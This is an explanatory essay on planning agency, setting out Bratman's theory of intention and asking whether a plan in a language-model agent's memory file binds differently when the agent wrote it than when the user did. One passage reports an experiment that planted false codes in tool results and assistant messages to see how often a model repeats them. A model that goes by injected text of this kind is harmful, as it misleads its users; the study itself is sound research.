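# Planning agency and the force of one's own plans: when a stored plan is an intention and when it is an instruction

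## Two identical plans with different authors

Planning agency is the capacity to decide now what to do later, and to let that decision guide further thought until it is time to act. The best-known account is the planning theory of the American philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday has stopped weighing whether to go. They look for a ticket, turn down a Friday lunch at home, and do not reconsider without a reason. A friend's suggestion to fly to Boston has none of these effects until the person adopts it.

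Software has made it harder to tell an intention from an instruction. Programs that use language models now carry out jobs lasting hours or days, and they store their plans in text files that their users can also edit. A plan here is a partial description of what to do, which someone may intend, order or merely read. An instruction is a directive from someone else.

Take a small case. An agent is repairing a program over two sessions. The program handles dates with an old library (a package of ready-made code), and it also has a web page that displays reports. At the start of the second session the agent finds this line in its memory file:

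> Finish moving the date code to the new library before touching the report page.

In case A, the agent wrote the line at the end of the first session. In case B, the user typed an identical line into the same file overnight.

### How a note reaches a later session

A language model is a program that takes text as input and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. A language-model agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, describes the usual arrangement. The input is a list of messages, each marked with a conversational role that shows where it came from: "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's own, "tool" for a program's output, and other roles for the application's developer and OpenAI. To open a file, the model produces a message addressed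 to a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the list as a new message, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model marks the end of its turn.

At each step the model works from that list and its trained parameters, which ordinary use does not change. The list has a maximum length, called the context window, and each new session starts a new list. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers, "any state the agent built up is gone" when a session ends. So the agent in the second session does not remember the first as a programmer remembers yesterday. If the agent considered three orders for doing the work and rejected two, the later session has no record of this unless the software saved one.

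The common remedy is a memory file, which is stored text that the software loads into the model's input in a later session. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town of twenty-five characters, in which the software stored each character's experiences in ordinary language and retrieved them when the character had to plan. Coding agents now do something similar with files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* sets out a procedure for developers in which a standing instruction at the top of the input tells the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. The model requests a listing of the directory and then a particular file, and the developer's application returns each in turn, with the file's lines numbered.

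The line about the date code would therefore arrive as, perhaps, line 12 of a numbered listing, in a message with the same role as a calculator's output. Even in case A, where the model wrote the line, it does not come back under the assistant role. Other products deliver stored text differently. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user's standing instructions arrive as a user message, and the agent's own notes have a separate file.

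Anthropic's memory stores save a version of each change, and developers can check who changed what and when through a separate interface. The model does not receive this log with the text, so an agent can read a line without having the record of who wrote it.

### Four cases

Agents write plans into their memory. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), a test of models working in teams, about 75% of one Gemini model's memory entries contained a word for planning or the future, compared with 37% for a Gemma model. Those entries lasted for a single episode and were mostly about the next few moves, so they are weak evidence about plans that must last from one session to the next. Anthropic's advice for long software projects is closer to the worked case. It recommends that the first session set up a log of what it has done and what comes next, and that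 each later session begin by reading the log.

Case B is just as ordinary. Claude Code's memory files are plain text that the user can edit at any time, and developers can write to an agent's memory store before the agent first runs.

In both A and B the line carries no author's name. Two more cases separate the true author from the apparent one.

| Case | Who wrote the line | How it reaches the second session |
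|---|---|---|
| A | The agent | In the memory file, with no author's name |
| B | The user | In the memory file, with no author's name |
| C | The user | In the memory file, under a label such as "notes you wrote last session" |
| D | The agent | In a message from the user, who has pasted it there |

C and D can happen without anyone intending to deceive the agent. C can happen when a user corrects a file that the software presents to the model as the model's own notes. D requires only that a user copy an item from yesterday's log to restart the work. OpenAI's interface lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never generated, so a conversational role is at best good evidence of who wrote a message. In case B, the agent may well mistake the user's line for its own even without a label, because the file containing it is called the agent's memory.

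One party can also write down a decision that another made. When a user asks Claude Code to remember that a project always uses a certain tool, the agent writes the note but the user made the choice. The four cases leave out this complication. In A and D the agent worked out the order of the repairs, and in B and C the user did.

### Function, norm and attribution

It is easy to run together three different questions about the line.

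One is the line's function, or what it does in the second session. Suppose the agent is halfway through the date code when it notices a misspelled heading on the report page that would take ten seconds to fix. If the line is working as a plan, the agent leaves the heading alone for now. It searches for the remaining uses of the old library, since it cannot finish without finding them, and it does not begin with half an hour of reconsidering whether the new library was a good idea. An experimenter can check this by deleting the line and running the session again.

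The norm concerns whether the agent ought to stick to the line. If the new library turns out to misread the dates in the oldest customer records, continuing would probably be a mistake, no matter how reliably the line leads the agent to do so.

Attribution concerns whose plan the agent takes the line to be. The most direct evidence is what the agent writes while it works. *XYEval* (2026), a study of how coding agents respond to bad advice, includes a prompt that has a model extract every statement about whose idea something was from an agent's reasoning. Statements like "My plan is to rewrite the validate method" are separated from statements like "The user suggested modifying auth.py". The same sorting would work on the date-code line, though an agent's remarks about where a plan came from need not reveal why it acted.

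The answers can differ. An agent might leave the report page alone just as faithfully in B as in A, and the norm might still differ. If the agent chose the order of work, it may be free to change it when it finds a better one. If the user chose the order, perhaps because a colleague is editing the report page that week, the agent should probably ask first. In C, the agent may wrongly write "as I planned" without this changing what it does next. Or, in A, it may correctly write that it had planned to finish the date code and then open the report page anyway, in which case the attribution is right but the line has had no function.

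### The case for a difference

This section examines the claim that the line works as an intention in A but only as an instruction in B. In Bratman's theory, the norms of intention require an agent to keep its plans consistent, settle on the means in time, and not reconsider without cause. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, describing intentions as commitments that an agent uses to filter its options.

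Hubbs (2016) argues in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*, a study of the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that an instruction differs from one's own intention because it can be refused. An order can go unfulfilled because the person who receives it tries and fails, or because they refuse. Accepting an order already involves forming an intention to do what it specifies, so trying and failing looks the same as it does with any other intention. Someone who refuses never forms the intention, and so has not performed badly at anything. Hubbs argues that one's own intentions leave no room for refusal, because to set oneself an end is to intend it, and to reject the end is to stop intending it.

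In case B, then, the agent in the second session must decide whether to take up the user's line, a decision it does not face in case A. Philosophers would call this adoption, which means coming to intend a plan that someone else proposed or ordered. If the agent in B reads the line and goes straight to the report page, it may have disobeyed the user, but it has not abandoned a plan of its own. If the agent in A does the same, it has either slipped or changed its mind.

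An obedient agent may well behave the same way in both cases, because in B it adopts the user's plan at once. The cases still differ in what had to happen before the line could guide the work, and in what would stop it from doing so. If the user says "ignore what I put in that file", the agent in B loses its reason for following the plan. In A, the user put nothing in the file to withdraw, so the agent's own reasons for the order of work still stand.

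The claim can hold even when the two plans are worded identically, because the same text can relate to action in two quite different ways. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry retells Anscombe's example of a shopper with a list and a detective who follows, writing down what goes into the basket. The two lists may match word for word. But if list and basket disagree, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket. The shopper and the detective each know which of the two they are, while an agent opening its memory file needs some way to find out. The claim also assumes that the two sessions belong to one agent, so that a decision made in the first can still count as the agent's own in the second.

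### The case against

The rival claim is that identical text in an identical place must have identical effects, whoever wrote it. *Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) gives the argument for this claim in a proposal about how agent software should keep records. Suppose two different histories leave the model with the instruction "email the vendor after confirming approval." The approval is current in one history, but in the other a later decision has replaced it since the last session. If the software passes on the sentence without its source, date or present validity, the model receives the same input in both cases. With only that input to go on, it must act the same way in both, and so must go wrong in at least one.

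Let *x* be the complete input and *P*(*a* | *x*) the probability that a given model, with given settings, produces output *a*. The past affects the output only through *x*. If *x*<sub>A</sub> = *x*<sub>B</sub>, then *P*(*a* | *x*<sub>A</sub>) = *P*(*a* | *x*<sub>B</sub>) for every *a*. Two runs can still differ, because models' outputs are usually sampled partly at random, but a run of A and a run of B will differ no more than two runs of A would. The same holds over a whole session if the files and tools also respond the same way in both cases.

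Suppose a model attributes the unmarked line to itself with probability *p* and otherwise to the user. It is right with probability *p* in A and 1 − *p* in B. If the two cases are equally common, it will be right half the time on average, whatever the value of *p* and however capable the model is.

The argument requires "identical place" to cover the role of the message, any label above the line, its position in the sequence, all the text around it, and anything the agent can look up. If the project's change history shows that the user edited the memory file, an agent that opens the history gets different input in B than in A, and the argument no longer applies. Even a date might reveal the author, since Claude Code adds the time of writing to some of the notes that the agent saves.

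An experiment with Claude Opus 5 shows how hard it can be to vary a text's role without also changing its position. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, planted a false code for an item in the conversation and then asked the model for the item's code. The model repeated the false code in 7 of 24 trials when it came in a tool result and in none of 24 when it came in an earlier assistant message. In a second test, Bronder announced two records in advance and put both in the user's final turn, one as a tool result and one as plain text. The model repeated the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result held it and in all 60 when the plain text did. The gap in the first test could therefore have come from the role, the position or the lack of an announcement. The experiment covered one model and one artificial task, and the model had to report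 a fact rather than follow a plan.

Labels can matter. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested openly corrected a false claim more often when a copy of it appeared under an outside role than when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. The rival claim is compatible with that result, because changing the label changes the input. For the same reason, it implies nothing about C and D. It does rule out any effect of authorship on behavior that reaches the model through no label, position or other trace. If a label can produce the effect, a false label should produce it just as a true one would. If an agent holds to the user's line more firmly in case C than when the label correctly names the user, the label is responsible, since the user wrote the line both times.

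Shen's argument requires two histories that call for different actions, so it already implies that what an agent ought to do can depend on facts missing from its input. The agent in case B might be obliged to ask the user before dropping the plan, even though it cannot tell B from A. Shen's remedy is to supply the missing facts, including where a record came from and who owns a goal. An agent could then tell the user's line from its own, provided the label is correct.

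## How a plan shapes later decisions in Bratman's theory

To tell whether a stored plan works as an intention, we need an account of what intentions do. Bratman developed one in papers of the early 1980s and then at length in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). His theory is about people who catch flights, meet friends for lunch and spend years writing books, and who cannot decide everything at the last minute.

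### Why wanting and expecting are not enough

Philosophers of action have often started with what someone is doing now. For example, a person raises an arm because they want a cab and believe that raising an arm will bring one. On this approach, the intention is just that desire and belief, related in the right way to the movement. An intention to fly home on Sunday would then be a similar mixture of wanting to fly home and expecting to.

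In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) starts from plans for the future and argues that they guide conduct in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not. One sign is that people often settle on one of two options they find equally attractive. Suppose a traveller has no preference between the 9:40 and 10:10 trains and picks the 9:40. Neither train has become better, but the traveller now buys a ticket, sets an alarm and tells a friend when to be at the station.

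A defender of the older approach can answer that the traveller's beliefs have changed, because the traveller now expects to be on the 9:40. The British philosopher H. P. Grice included this kind of belief in his definition of intending something, which is to will it and to believe that one will do it as a result. Bratman's counterexample is a cyclist who plans to stop at a bookstore on the way home but tends to go into "automatic pilot" once on the bike. The cyclist still plans to stop there, but believes neither that they will nor that they won't.

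Desires can also rationally conflict in ways that intentions cannot. A person can want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, without being irrational, but it would be a mistake to intend to do both.

Bratman describes his argument against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs as indirect. He sketches a theory in which intentions are separate states of mind and treats its plausibility as evidence against the reduction. This does not prove that no complicated set of desires and beliefs could play the same role. We can probably distinguish an intention from an instruction without settling that dispute, because both sides can ask whether a stored plan plays the role of an intention.

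### Why settle anything in advance

Livingston (1993), in *Le dilemme de Bratman*, sets out a dilemma that can make planning look like a bad idea. Nobody can foresee the future well, so a person who commits firmly will end up carrying out plans that no longer suit. But if the person is free to drop any plan when the time comes, the person really decides only then, and the earlier planning was a waste of time.

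In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for planning. One is that thinking takes time and effort, and the moment of action is often a poor time for it. *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* makes the related point that conditions for deliberation may improve or worsen over time. Someone who can think clearly on Tuesday evening but expects a hectic Friday does well to decide on Tuesday what to do on Friday, and then to follow that plan.

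The other reason is coordination with other people and with oneself at other times. If Bratman has settled on flying back on Sunday, his spouse can plan to meet him, and he can arrange the rest of his weekend around the flight. Livingston gives the example of a Parisian who waits until the end of July to think about the summer holidays.

Neither reason depends on what the person wants. Being able to settle things early helps with nearly any goal, so Bratman calls it "a kind of universal means".

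### From an unfinished plan to an action

The flight home is also Bratman's main example of how a plan guides further thought. He intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial, since it leaves open how he will get from the hotel to the airport. He will miss the flight unless he settles this, so he needs to consider options that would get him there, such as a limo, a cab or a bus, and a museum visit is irrelevant to that decision.

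Suppose a man is choosing between a limo, a cab and a bus. The limo leaves in the afternoon, when he plans to meet an old friend, so he rules it out without comparing its comfort with the pleasure of the friend's company. In this way, his existing plans act as a filter of admissibility. The cab and the bus are compatible with his plans, so he then weighs ordinary considerations such as speed and convenience against cost. If he decides to take a cab at 6 p.m., he will normally at least try to take one when he sees that it is 6 p.m.

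The intention to fly helps determine which considerations get weighed, rather than being one more consideration alongside speed and cost. Bratman says that intentions provide "framework reasons", whose force depends in the end on how well the whole practice of planning serves what the person rationally wants. Whether having made a plan is itself a reason to carry it out is a further question.

Plans also contain sub-plans, and a person can change a sub-plan while keeping the larger plan. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes a student who switches from criminal law to tort law but still plans to earn a law degree. The student therefore still has to settle questions about courses and fees.

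### Consistency, agglomeration, means-end coherence and stability

These roles come with standards that a planner can fail to meet. *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a summary of his later essays, lists four: consistency, agglomerativity, means-end coherence and stability over time.

Consistency requires that one's plans be jointly possible, given what one believes. Suppose a woman in London plans to have lunch with her parents in Leeds on Saturday and dinner at home the same evening. She finds a train home at four, so her plans are consistent. If she then learns that no trains or buses are running and that she has no other way back, she violates the norm by continuing to intend both. Bratman would say that her intentions are still weakly consistent, because nothing in the two meals themselves rules out having both, but that they lack the strong consistency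 he requires, because they conflict with her beliefs about transport.

Under the norm of agglomeration, if it is rational for someone to intend *A* and rational for them to intend *B*, then it should not be irrational for them to intend *A and B*. A man with £1,500 in savings who intends to buy a £700 bicycle and intends to take a £600 holiday can intend to do both. If he had only £1,000, he could afford either one but not both, and he would violate the norm if he kept each intention while refusing to intend both together.

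Beliefs about what is likely do not combine in this way. A person may think they are 60% likely to do one thing and 60% likely to do another. If the two are independent, the chance of doing both is only 36%. Bratman uses this difference to reject a weaker version of Grice's definition, in which intending to do something requires only believing that one is more likely than not to succeed.

Bratman also uses the requirement that intentions fit together to argue that someone can try to do something without intending to do it. Suppose a skilled player is playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and is rewarded for hitting the target in either. The games are linked so that both shut down if both targets are about to be hit. The player knows that hitting both is impossible, but sensibly tries for each. If trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, the player would have two intentions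 that could not both succeed, and would be irrational. Bratman thinks the player is not irrational. He concludes that the player does not strictly intend to hit either target, and perhaps intends only to try for each. If the player does hit one, they have still hit it intentionally.

Means-end coherence requires an agent who intends an end to settle in time on the means necessary to achieve it. Suppose a couple intend to go abroad in August and believe that renewing a passport takes six weeks. They can choose a hotel later, but they need to settle on applying for the passport by about the middle of June. If in late June they still intend to go and still hold these beliefs, but have made no decision about the passport, they violate the norm. The norm does not require a separate intention for every detail of an action. Bratman notes that a basketball player can intend to shoot a jump shot and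 know that this involves stopping on the left foot, without separately intending to stop on that foot.

Stability is the norm against reconsidering a prior intention unless something relevant has changed. Someone who decides on Monday to see the dentist on Thursday meets this norm by giving the appointment no more thought, and violates it by debating the appointment every morning without learning anything new. Stability comes in degrees. Bratman's 1987 book, quoted in Makowski's *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (2016), describes one disposition to reopen a plan over a slight surprise and another to reopen it only for something like an earthquake.

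Makowski objects that people also abandon intentions without reconsidering them, especially in unstable surroundings, and that Bratman deliberately leaves these cases aside. Makowski proposes adding a norm of "plasticity", under which planners should keep their plans flexible in response to the demands of their environment. The objection seems fair as a criticism of what Bratman's account omits, but it does not refute his account of reconsideration.

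### What it takes to reopen a plan

A person can go over the merits of a decision without reconsidering it. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, imagines someone who has decided to spend the holidays on Santorini and later idly runs through the arguments for and against, with no thought of changing the decision. To reconsider, this person would have to seriously reopen the question of whether the decision was right.

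People sometimes deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. In an example from Bratman's 1987 book that Livingston retells, a politician in a televised debate plans to attack a rival on a certain point, but the rival has just spoken on it very effectively. The politician wonders whether to drop the attack. There is no time for a proper review, an improvised line might go badly, and the campaign team prepared the attack with care, so the politician decides to go ahead without reconsidering.

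Bratman argues that people usually do not deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. They cannot do so every time something unexpected happens, so they rely on habits of noticing problems, and either carry on or go straight into reconsidering. Livingston reports Bratman's suggestion that a good habit responds to a problem *for* a plan and ignores the ordinary problems *posed by* a plan. A lecturer who wakes with a fever and a sore throat has a problem of the first kind and has cause to ask whether to give the lecture at all, while one who has not decided whether to sit or stand has a detail to fill in.

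A general policy can guide action as a habit does, but the person has adopted it knowingly. Hatzistavrou's example is a personal rule against smoking. A smoker who reconsiders at every offer of a cigarette is not really treating abstinence as a rule. While the rule holds, it settles what to do on many occasions without a new decision each time.

In Bratman's theory, whether new information should prompt an agent to reconsider a plan depends on how it affects the plan. An agent who comes to believe that the plan cannot be carried out must reconsider, since nobody can rationally intend what they believe to be impossible. An agent who finds another reason in favor of the plan normally has no cause to reconsider. The hard cases fall between these two. For example, someone who has chosen the theater over a piano concert might arrive to find that the tickets cost more than expected, though they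 can still afford one, or might learn on the way that a string quartet is also playing.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best given present information. On that view, the earlier decision has no further influence once the information changes. Bratman thinks this overlooks the effort of reconsidering. Changing the plan for the evening means comparing the alternatives again, working out how to get to the other hall, and checking what else depended on the first choice, such as where to meet a friend afterwards.

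Acting on a plan can also create new reasons to continue, which Bratman calls the snowball effect. Once the traveller has paid for a nonrefundable ticket on the 9:40, that train is the better choice. Davidson could easily accept this. Bratman is most interested in a different kind of stability, in which a person reasonably keeps to a plan that they would have dropped if they had reconsidered it.

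### When it pays to leave a plan closed

An invented numerical example shows how that can be reasonable. Let *c* be the value lost by reopening a plan, *p* the chance of finding an improvement, and *g* the value gained from the improvement. On average, reopening is worthwhile when *p* × *g* is greater than *c*.

Suppose that reopening a plan takes effort equivalent to 2 units of value and has a 5% chance of turning up an improvement worth 10. The expected gain is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so each reopening loses 1.5 units on average. Over a hundred occasions, a person who always reopened would use 200 units of effort to find about five improvements, worth 50 in total. A person who never reopened would miss those improvements but end up about 150 units better off.

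If the chance of an improvement rises to 30%, the expected gain is 3 units and reopening yields a net gain of 1 unit on average. With these values, the two habits do equally well at a 20% chance. A more valuable improvement also favors reopening, but at a 5% chance it would have to be worth more than 40 units to make reopening worthwhile.

A person can do better than both habits by reopening the plan only when there is a visible sign of trouble, such as an unexpected price. Suppose such a sign appears on ten of the original hundred occasions, and four of the five improvements are among those ten. This person spends 20 units and gains 40.

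Bratman calls a case *would-change* if a person who reconsidered would reasonably change their mind. It is also *worth it* if the benefit of changing exceeds the burden of reconsidering, as in each of the five cases (10 against 2). If the benefit were only 1, a better option would still exist, but finding it would not be worth the burden. Ideally, people's habits would lead them to reconsider only in worth-it cases, though Bratman does not expect anyone's habits to be so finely tuned.

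### Judging habits by their results

These calculations compare habits over many occasions, which is how Bratman thinks we should judge a person who keeps to a plan without deliberating. His view has two tiers. At the upper tier, a habit of reconsideration is reasonable if it can be expected to help satisfy the person's rational desires well enough in the long run, even if it isn't the best habit possible. At the lower tier, not reconsidering on a particular occasion was reasonable if it resulted from a reasonable habit.

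If it was reasonable to form the intention and it is reasonable not to reconsider it, it is reasonable to hold it and act on it. If the politician's line of attack was foolish from the start, having a good reason not to review it during the debate does not make it sensible. In Livingston's reconstruction, Bratman wants his theory to exclude such "bootstrapping", in which an irrational intention becomes rational merely because its holder had good reason not to reconsider it.

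The effects on cooperation also count as results. If you know I rarely break lunch dates, you will be more willing to make one with me and to go out of your way to keep it. A writer who can trust themselves not to abandon a book at the first difficulty has a better reason to make sacrifices for it now. In the example with a 30% chance, reopening the plan gained 1 unit on average. If it also disrupted other people's arrangements, with an average loss of 1.5 units, the habit of reopening would lose 0.5 units on average, and leaving the plan closed would again be better.

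Livingston objects that this way of judging is too forgiving. Someone who has invested heavily in a project might conclude, through plainly bad reasoning, that an obstacle is insurmountable, and start reconsidering the project. On Bratman's view, the lapse is excusable if the person's general habits are good. Livingston would instead assess the reasoning on that occasion, and adds that hardly anyone can work out the lifetime consequences of a habit. This standard seems right for an observer who can see the mistake, but it is less help to the person making the plan, who cannot examine every case and still needs some way of deciding when to reconsider.

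Hinchman (2017) raises the more basic question of why an earlier decision should settle what is rational now if the person would drop the plan on reconsidering it. Hinchman answers that committing oneself is partly expecting one's later self to be "swept along" by a story in which it takes part. Bratman's answer doesn't depend on a story. It requires only that reconsidering takes agents time and effort and that their plans depend on one another.

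### McClennen and the toxin

But suppose someone sees clearly that this is one of the five occasions in a hundred, and that they would gain 10 units and lose 2. Should they keep to the plan because keeping to plans is a good habit? The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised a similar problem about moral rules. Someone might accept the rule of keeping promises because of its good results, but see that breaking a particular promise would have the best results. Smart called keeping the promise anyway "superstitious rule-worship".

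Bratman responds by restricting his two-tier view. When it is obvious to someone that reconsidering would be worth it, they must reconsider, just as they must when they learn that the plan is impossible. The only exception is when they have a special reason to distrust their own judgment, as they might after several drinks. The habit therefore applies only when it is not obvious whether reconsidering would be worth it.

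The American philosopher Edward McClennen would drop the restriction. His test case adapts a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you sick but not kill you. A machine checks at midnight whether you have the intention and whether you are the kind of person who would carry it out. If you pass, the money is in your account by morning, before you drink, and nobody can take it back.

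By the afternoon, drinking can only make you sick. If you are going to refuse then, an accurate machine will detect this at midnight and you will get nothing. McClennen recommends being a "resolute chooser", who forms the intention and then drinks. He treats the puzzle as a problem of coordination between a person's earlier and later selves, and argues that Bratman's own appeal to the benefits of coordination supports a policy of not reconsidering here. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that he recommends following through only on plans that are defensible both when the person makes them and when the time comes to act.

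Bratman accepts that coordination has benefits beyond saving time, but denies that this makes it rational to drink the toxin. By the afternoon drinking is obviously pointless, so a reasonable person reconsiders and does not drink. Bratman later added that a person's earlier and later selves cannot strike a real bargain, because the earlier self is no longer around when the later one acts and cannot respond if the later self breaks the deal.

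Bratman and McClennen disagree about what a person may take into account in the afternoon. Bratman allows only what drinking or refusing can still affect. McClennen lets the person consider which policy leaves them better off overall, and his resolute chooser ends the day sick but a million dollars richer than Bratman's planner. That result counts against Bratman's restriction. McClennen's view faces Smart's objection, since it requires a person to drink a toxin even though they can see that drinking it achieves nothing. The two views rarely differ over lunch dates and book projects because, as Bratman remarks, dropping such a plan seldom becomes the obviously best option.

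### What something must do to count as an intention

On this theory, a state of mind is an intention because of the roles it plays. Bratman gives the example of a marathon runner who intends to reach the track by 9 a.m. and expects the race to wear down their sneakers. Both things will happen because of the runner's plan, but the runner intends only the first. Bratman himself contrasts the intention with the expectation in two roles, reasoning about means and guiding conduct. The other rows of the table apply his remaining roles to the same runner.

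| Role | Reaching the track by 9 a.m. (intended) | Wearing down the sneakers (only expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Settles a question | The runner has stopped asking whether to be there by then | The runner never had to decide whether to wear them down |
| Raises questions of means | The runner works out how to get there | The runner looks for no way of wearing them down |
| Filters options | A long breakfast at 8:45 is out | A friend's offer of older shoes is welcome |
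| Resists reopening | A light drizzle does not restart the debate about going | There is no decision to protect |
| Guides conduct at the time | The runner sets off and changes route if a road is closed | The runner does not check the soles and adjust their stride |

An intention does not require confidence in success, as the example of the cyclist bound for the bookstore shows. The plan can also be incomplete and open to revision. It need not be backed by a stronger desire than its rivals, since a person can settle on one of two equally good trains.

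An intention may also violate the norms and still be an intention. Bratman allows that someone might, irrationally, intend to stop at the bookstore while believing that they will not. But he expects that people who notice a conflict between their intentions will normally try to revise them. If the runner remembers a promise to drive a neighbor to the station at nine, they will call the neighbor or give up the race. If they notice that the race will ruin sneakers they had hoped to keep, they may be sorry, but that hope is not an intention, so they have no conflicting intentions to revise.

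## Whether having made a plan is a reason to follow it

The marathon runner had reasons to run before deciding to, such as months of training and a liking for races. Did the decision add another? If it did, the agent would have a reason to follow the line about the date code in case A, where the agent decided on it, that it lacks in case B, where the user typed it in. Bratman's account of what plans do leaves this open. A plan might shape a person's thinking in all the ways he describes without giving them any more reason to follow it than they had before making it.

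### The bootstrapping objection

Suppose a man can drive home by road or across a frozen lake. The lake is ten minutes quicker, but the ice may be thin. His reasons for taking the road are worth 10 units and his reasons for crossing the lake are worth 8, but he decides to cross the lake. If the decision gave him a new reason worth 3 units, crossing would be worth 11, and he ought to do it. He would have made a foolish act reasonable just by deciding on it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Bratman himself raised the objection in his 1987 book.

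Making the new reason weaker does not remove the problem. If deciding adds *w* units, deciding on any option less than *w* units worse than the best makes it the best. With *w* = 1, crossing the lake is still a mistake, but deciding on an option half a unit worse than its rival makes it the better choice.

The objection applies only to the idea that deciding to do something is in itself a reason to do it. The snowball effect is unaffected, since a nonrefundable ticket is a real reason to take that train.

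Still, Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, finds it hard to deny that decisions affect what it is rational for a person to do, and treats their effect on the person's reasons as a separate question. Suppose the man knows he cannot get to the ice and cross it without fetching the key to a locked gate. If he still intends to cross but does nothing about the key, he has made a second mistake on top of the first.

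### Two ways out of a conflict

The usual way to explain the second mistake without bootstrapping turns on the scope of the word "ought". There are two ways to state the norm of means-end coherence:

- Narrow scope: if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary, you ought to intend the means.
- Wide scope: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary, you intend the means.

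The narrow norm requires the man to fetch the key, which is bad advice. The wide norm requires him only to avoid a combination of attitudes, which he can do by fetching the key or by giving up the lake. His reasons favor giving up the lake. On this reading, intending an act requires coherence but adds no reason to do it. Broome (2001) defends a view of this kind in *Are intentions reasons?*

The same defense is harder to make for stability. Suppose you ought to make it the case that, if you intended something on Monday and nothing relevant has changed, you still intend it on Tuesday. On Monday the man can comply either by keeping his intention to cross the lake or by never forming it. By Tuesday he can't change what he intended on Monday, so he can comply only by still intending to cross, which is what a narrow norm would have required. The wide norm therefore still protects his foolish plan,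 which it was meant to avoid doing.

Broome avoids the bootstrapping by allowing a person to repudiate an intention without a reason. This leaves a weak norm, which forbids little more than letting an intention lapse without ever repudiating it. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, describes how Broome's later work explains the settled character of intentions as a result of coherence demands that apply at single times.

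Bratman's earlier defense of stability relied on the effort that reconsidering takes. That defense doesn't apply to what he called "frictionless deliberators", imaginary agents who think without effort. *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* uses such agents to ask whether any constraint across time would remain without the savings in effort.

### Whether the norms are real

Some philosophers think there are no such norms. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman finds an early version of this challenge in a 1991 paper by Hugh McCann, and credits Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny with developing it further. Raz called instrumental rationality a "myth" in the title of his paper, and Kolodny said the same of practical consistency in his. If coherence matters apart from the reasons for particular acts, what matters is what Kolodny calls "psychic tidiness". On the sceptics' view, the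 man's real error is to drive onto thin ice, and if failing to fetch the key keeps him off the lake, the incoherence may save his life. They argue that people who respond correctly to their reasons will mostly have coherent plans anyway, so no further norm is needed.

The two equally good trains are a difficulty for this view. The traveller's reasons permit taking either the 9:40 or the 10:10, yet it would be a mistake to intend to take both. The sceptic can reply that the second ticket wastes money and that aiming at the impossible is pointless. This seems a fair answer about consistency at one time. But if the traveller keeps switching between the trains, the sceptic can say only that switching is sometimes wasteful.

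Sergio Tenenbaum accepts that people can go wrong over time but doubts that we need a norm of stability to explain how. Suppose a woman intends to write a book this year. No single day off will prevent her from finishing it, so she takes every day off, and by the end of the year she hasn't written it. She kept her intention all year without reconsidering it, but she did not take sufficient means to carry it out. This is an ordinary failure of means-end rationality if we apply that standard to the whole year instead of to each morning. Bratman quotes Tenenbaum's remark that a synchronic norm, one about how things should be at a time, "is not necessarily a time-slice norm", because it may apply over an interval.

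Tenenbaum's explanation works less well if someone drops a book for a film in March and the film for a garden in June. She may have pursued each end well while she had it. Tenenbaum can call the switching a mistake only if it defeats some broader end of hers, such as finishing something. Most people have an end like that, so the explanation may miss few actual cases.

Cognitivists, including David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, keep the norms but derive them from norms on belief. They hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. On this view, the woman who intends to lunch in Leeds and dine in London believes that she will do both and also that she cannot, so her beliefs are inconsistent. The couple with no passport believe that they will go abroad and that they will go only if they apply, but do not believe that they will apply.

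The cyclist bound for the bookstore intends to stop without believing that he will, so he is a counterexample to the first step. Cognitivism also gives stability little support. Changing a belief without new evidence is normally a fault, but the traveller's main evidence that he would be on the 9:40 was his own decision to take it. When he switches to the 10:10, he loses that evidence, and his new belief fits the facts as well as his old one did.

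### Governing oneself over time

Bratman's later defense of stability begins with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man in occupied France must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. He regards the two options as non-comparable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal either, so a small extra consideration on one side need not settle the matter. He decides to stay. Later he changes his mind and decides to fight, though he has learned nothing new. Each time he acts on something he values, so he governs himself at each moment, but Bratman argues that by switching he governs himself less well over time.

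He lacks a connection between his earlier and later intentions, which Bratman explains by comparing it with people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do so partly through the other's intention, and each fits the details of their own work to the other's. A job candidate who decides in the morning how to answer difficult questions that evening has a similar relation to himself. In the morning he intends to act through the intention he will have in the evening, and in the evening he fills in the details to fit his plan. The influence goes only from earlier to later, as it does between the generations that build a cathedral.

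Someone who has just switched plans might ask why this connection is worth having. Bratman concedes that merely liking steadiness would amount to a preference for tidiness. He proposes instead that people who plan typically have the end of governing their own lives over time, and that this end is worth wanting. That end gives them a reason to stick with a plan, and the earlier decision determines what serving the end would involve. Other ends can outweigh it, as the wish not to drown should for the man at the lake. Bratman calls the resulting view "modest plan conservatism". A drawback is that the pressure to keep a plan depends on how much someone cares about governing their own life over time, and a person who did not care would need some further argument for coming to care.

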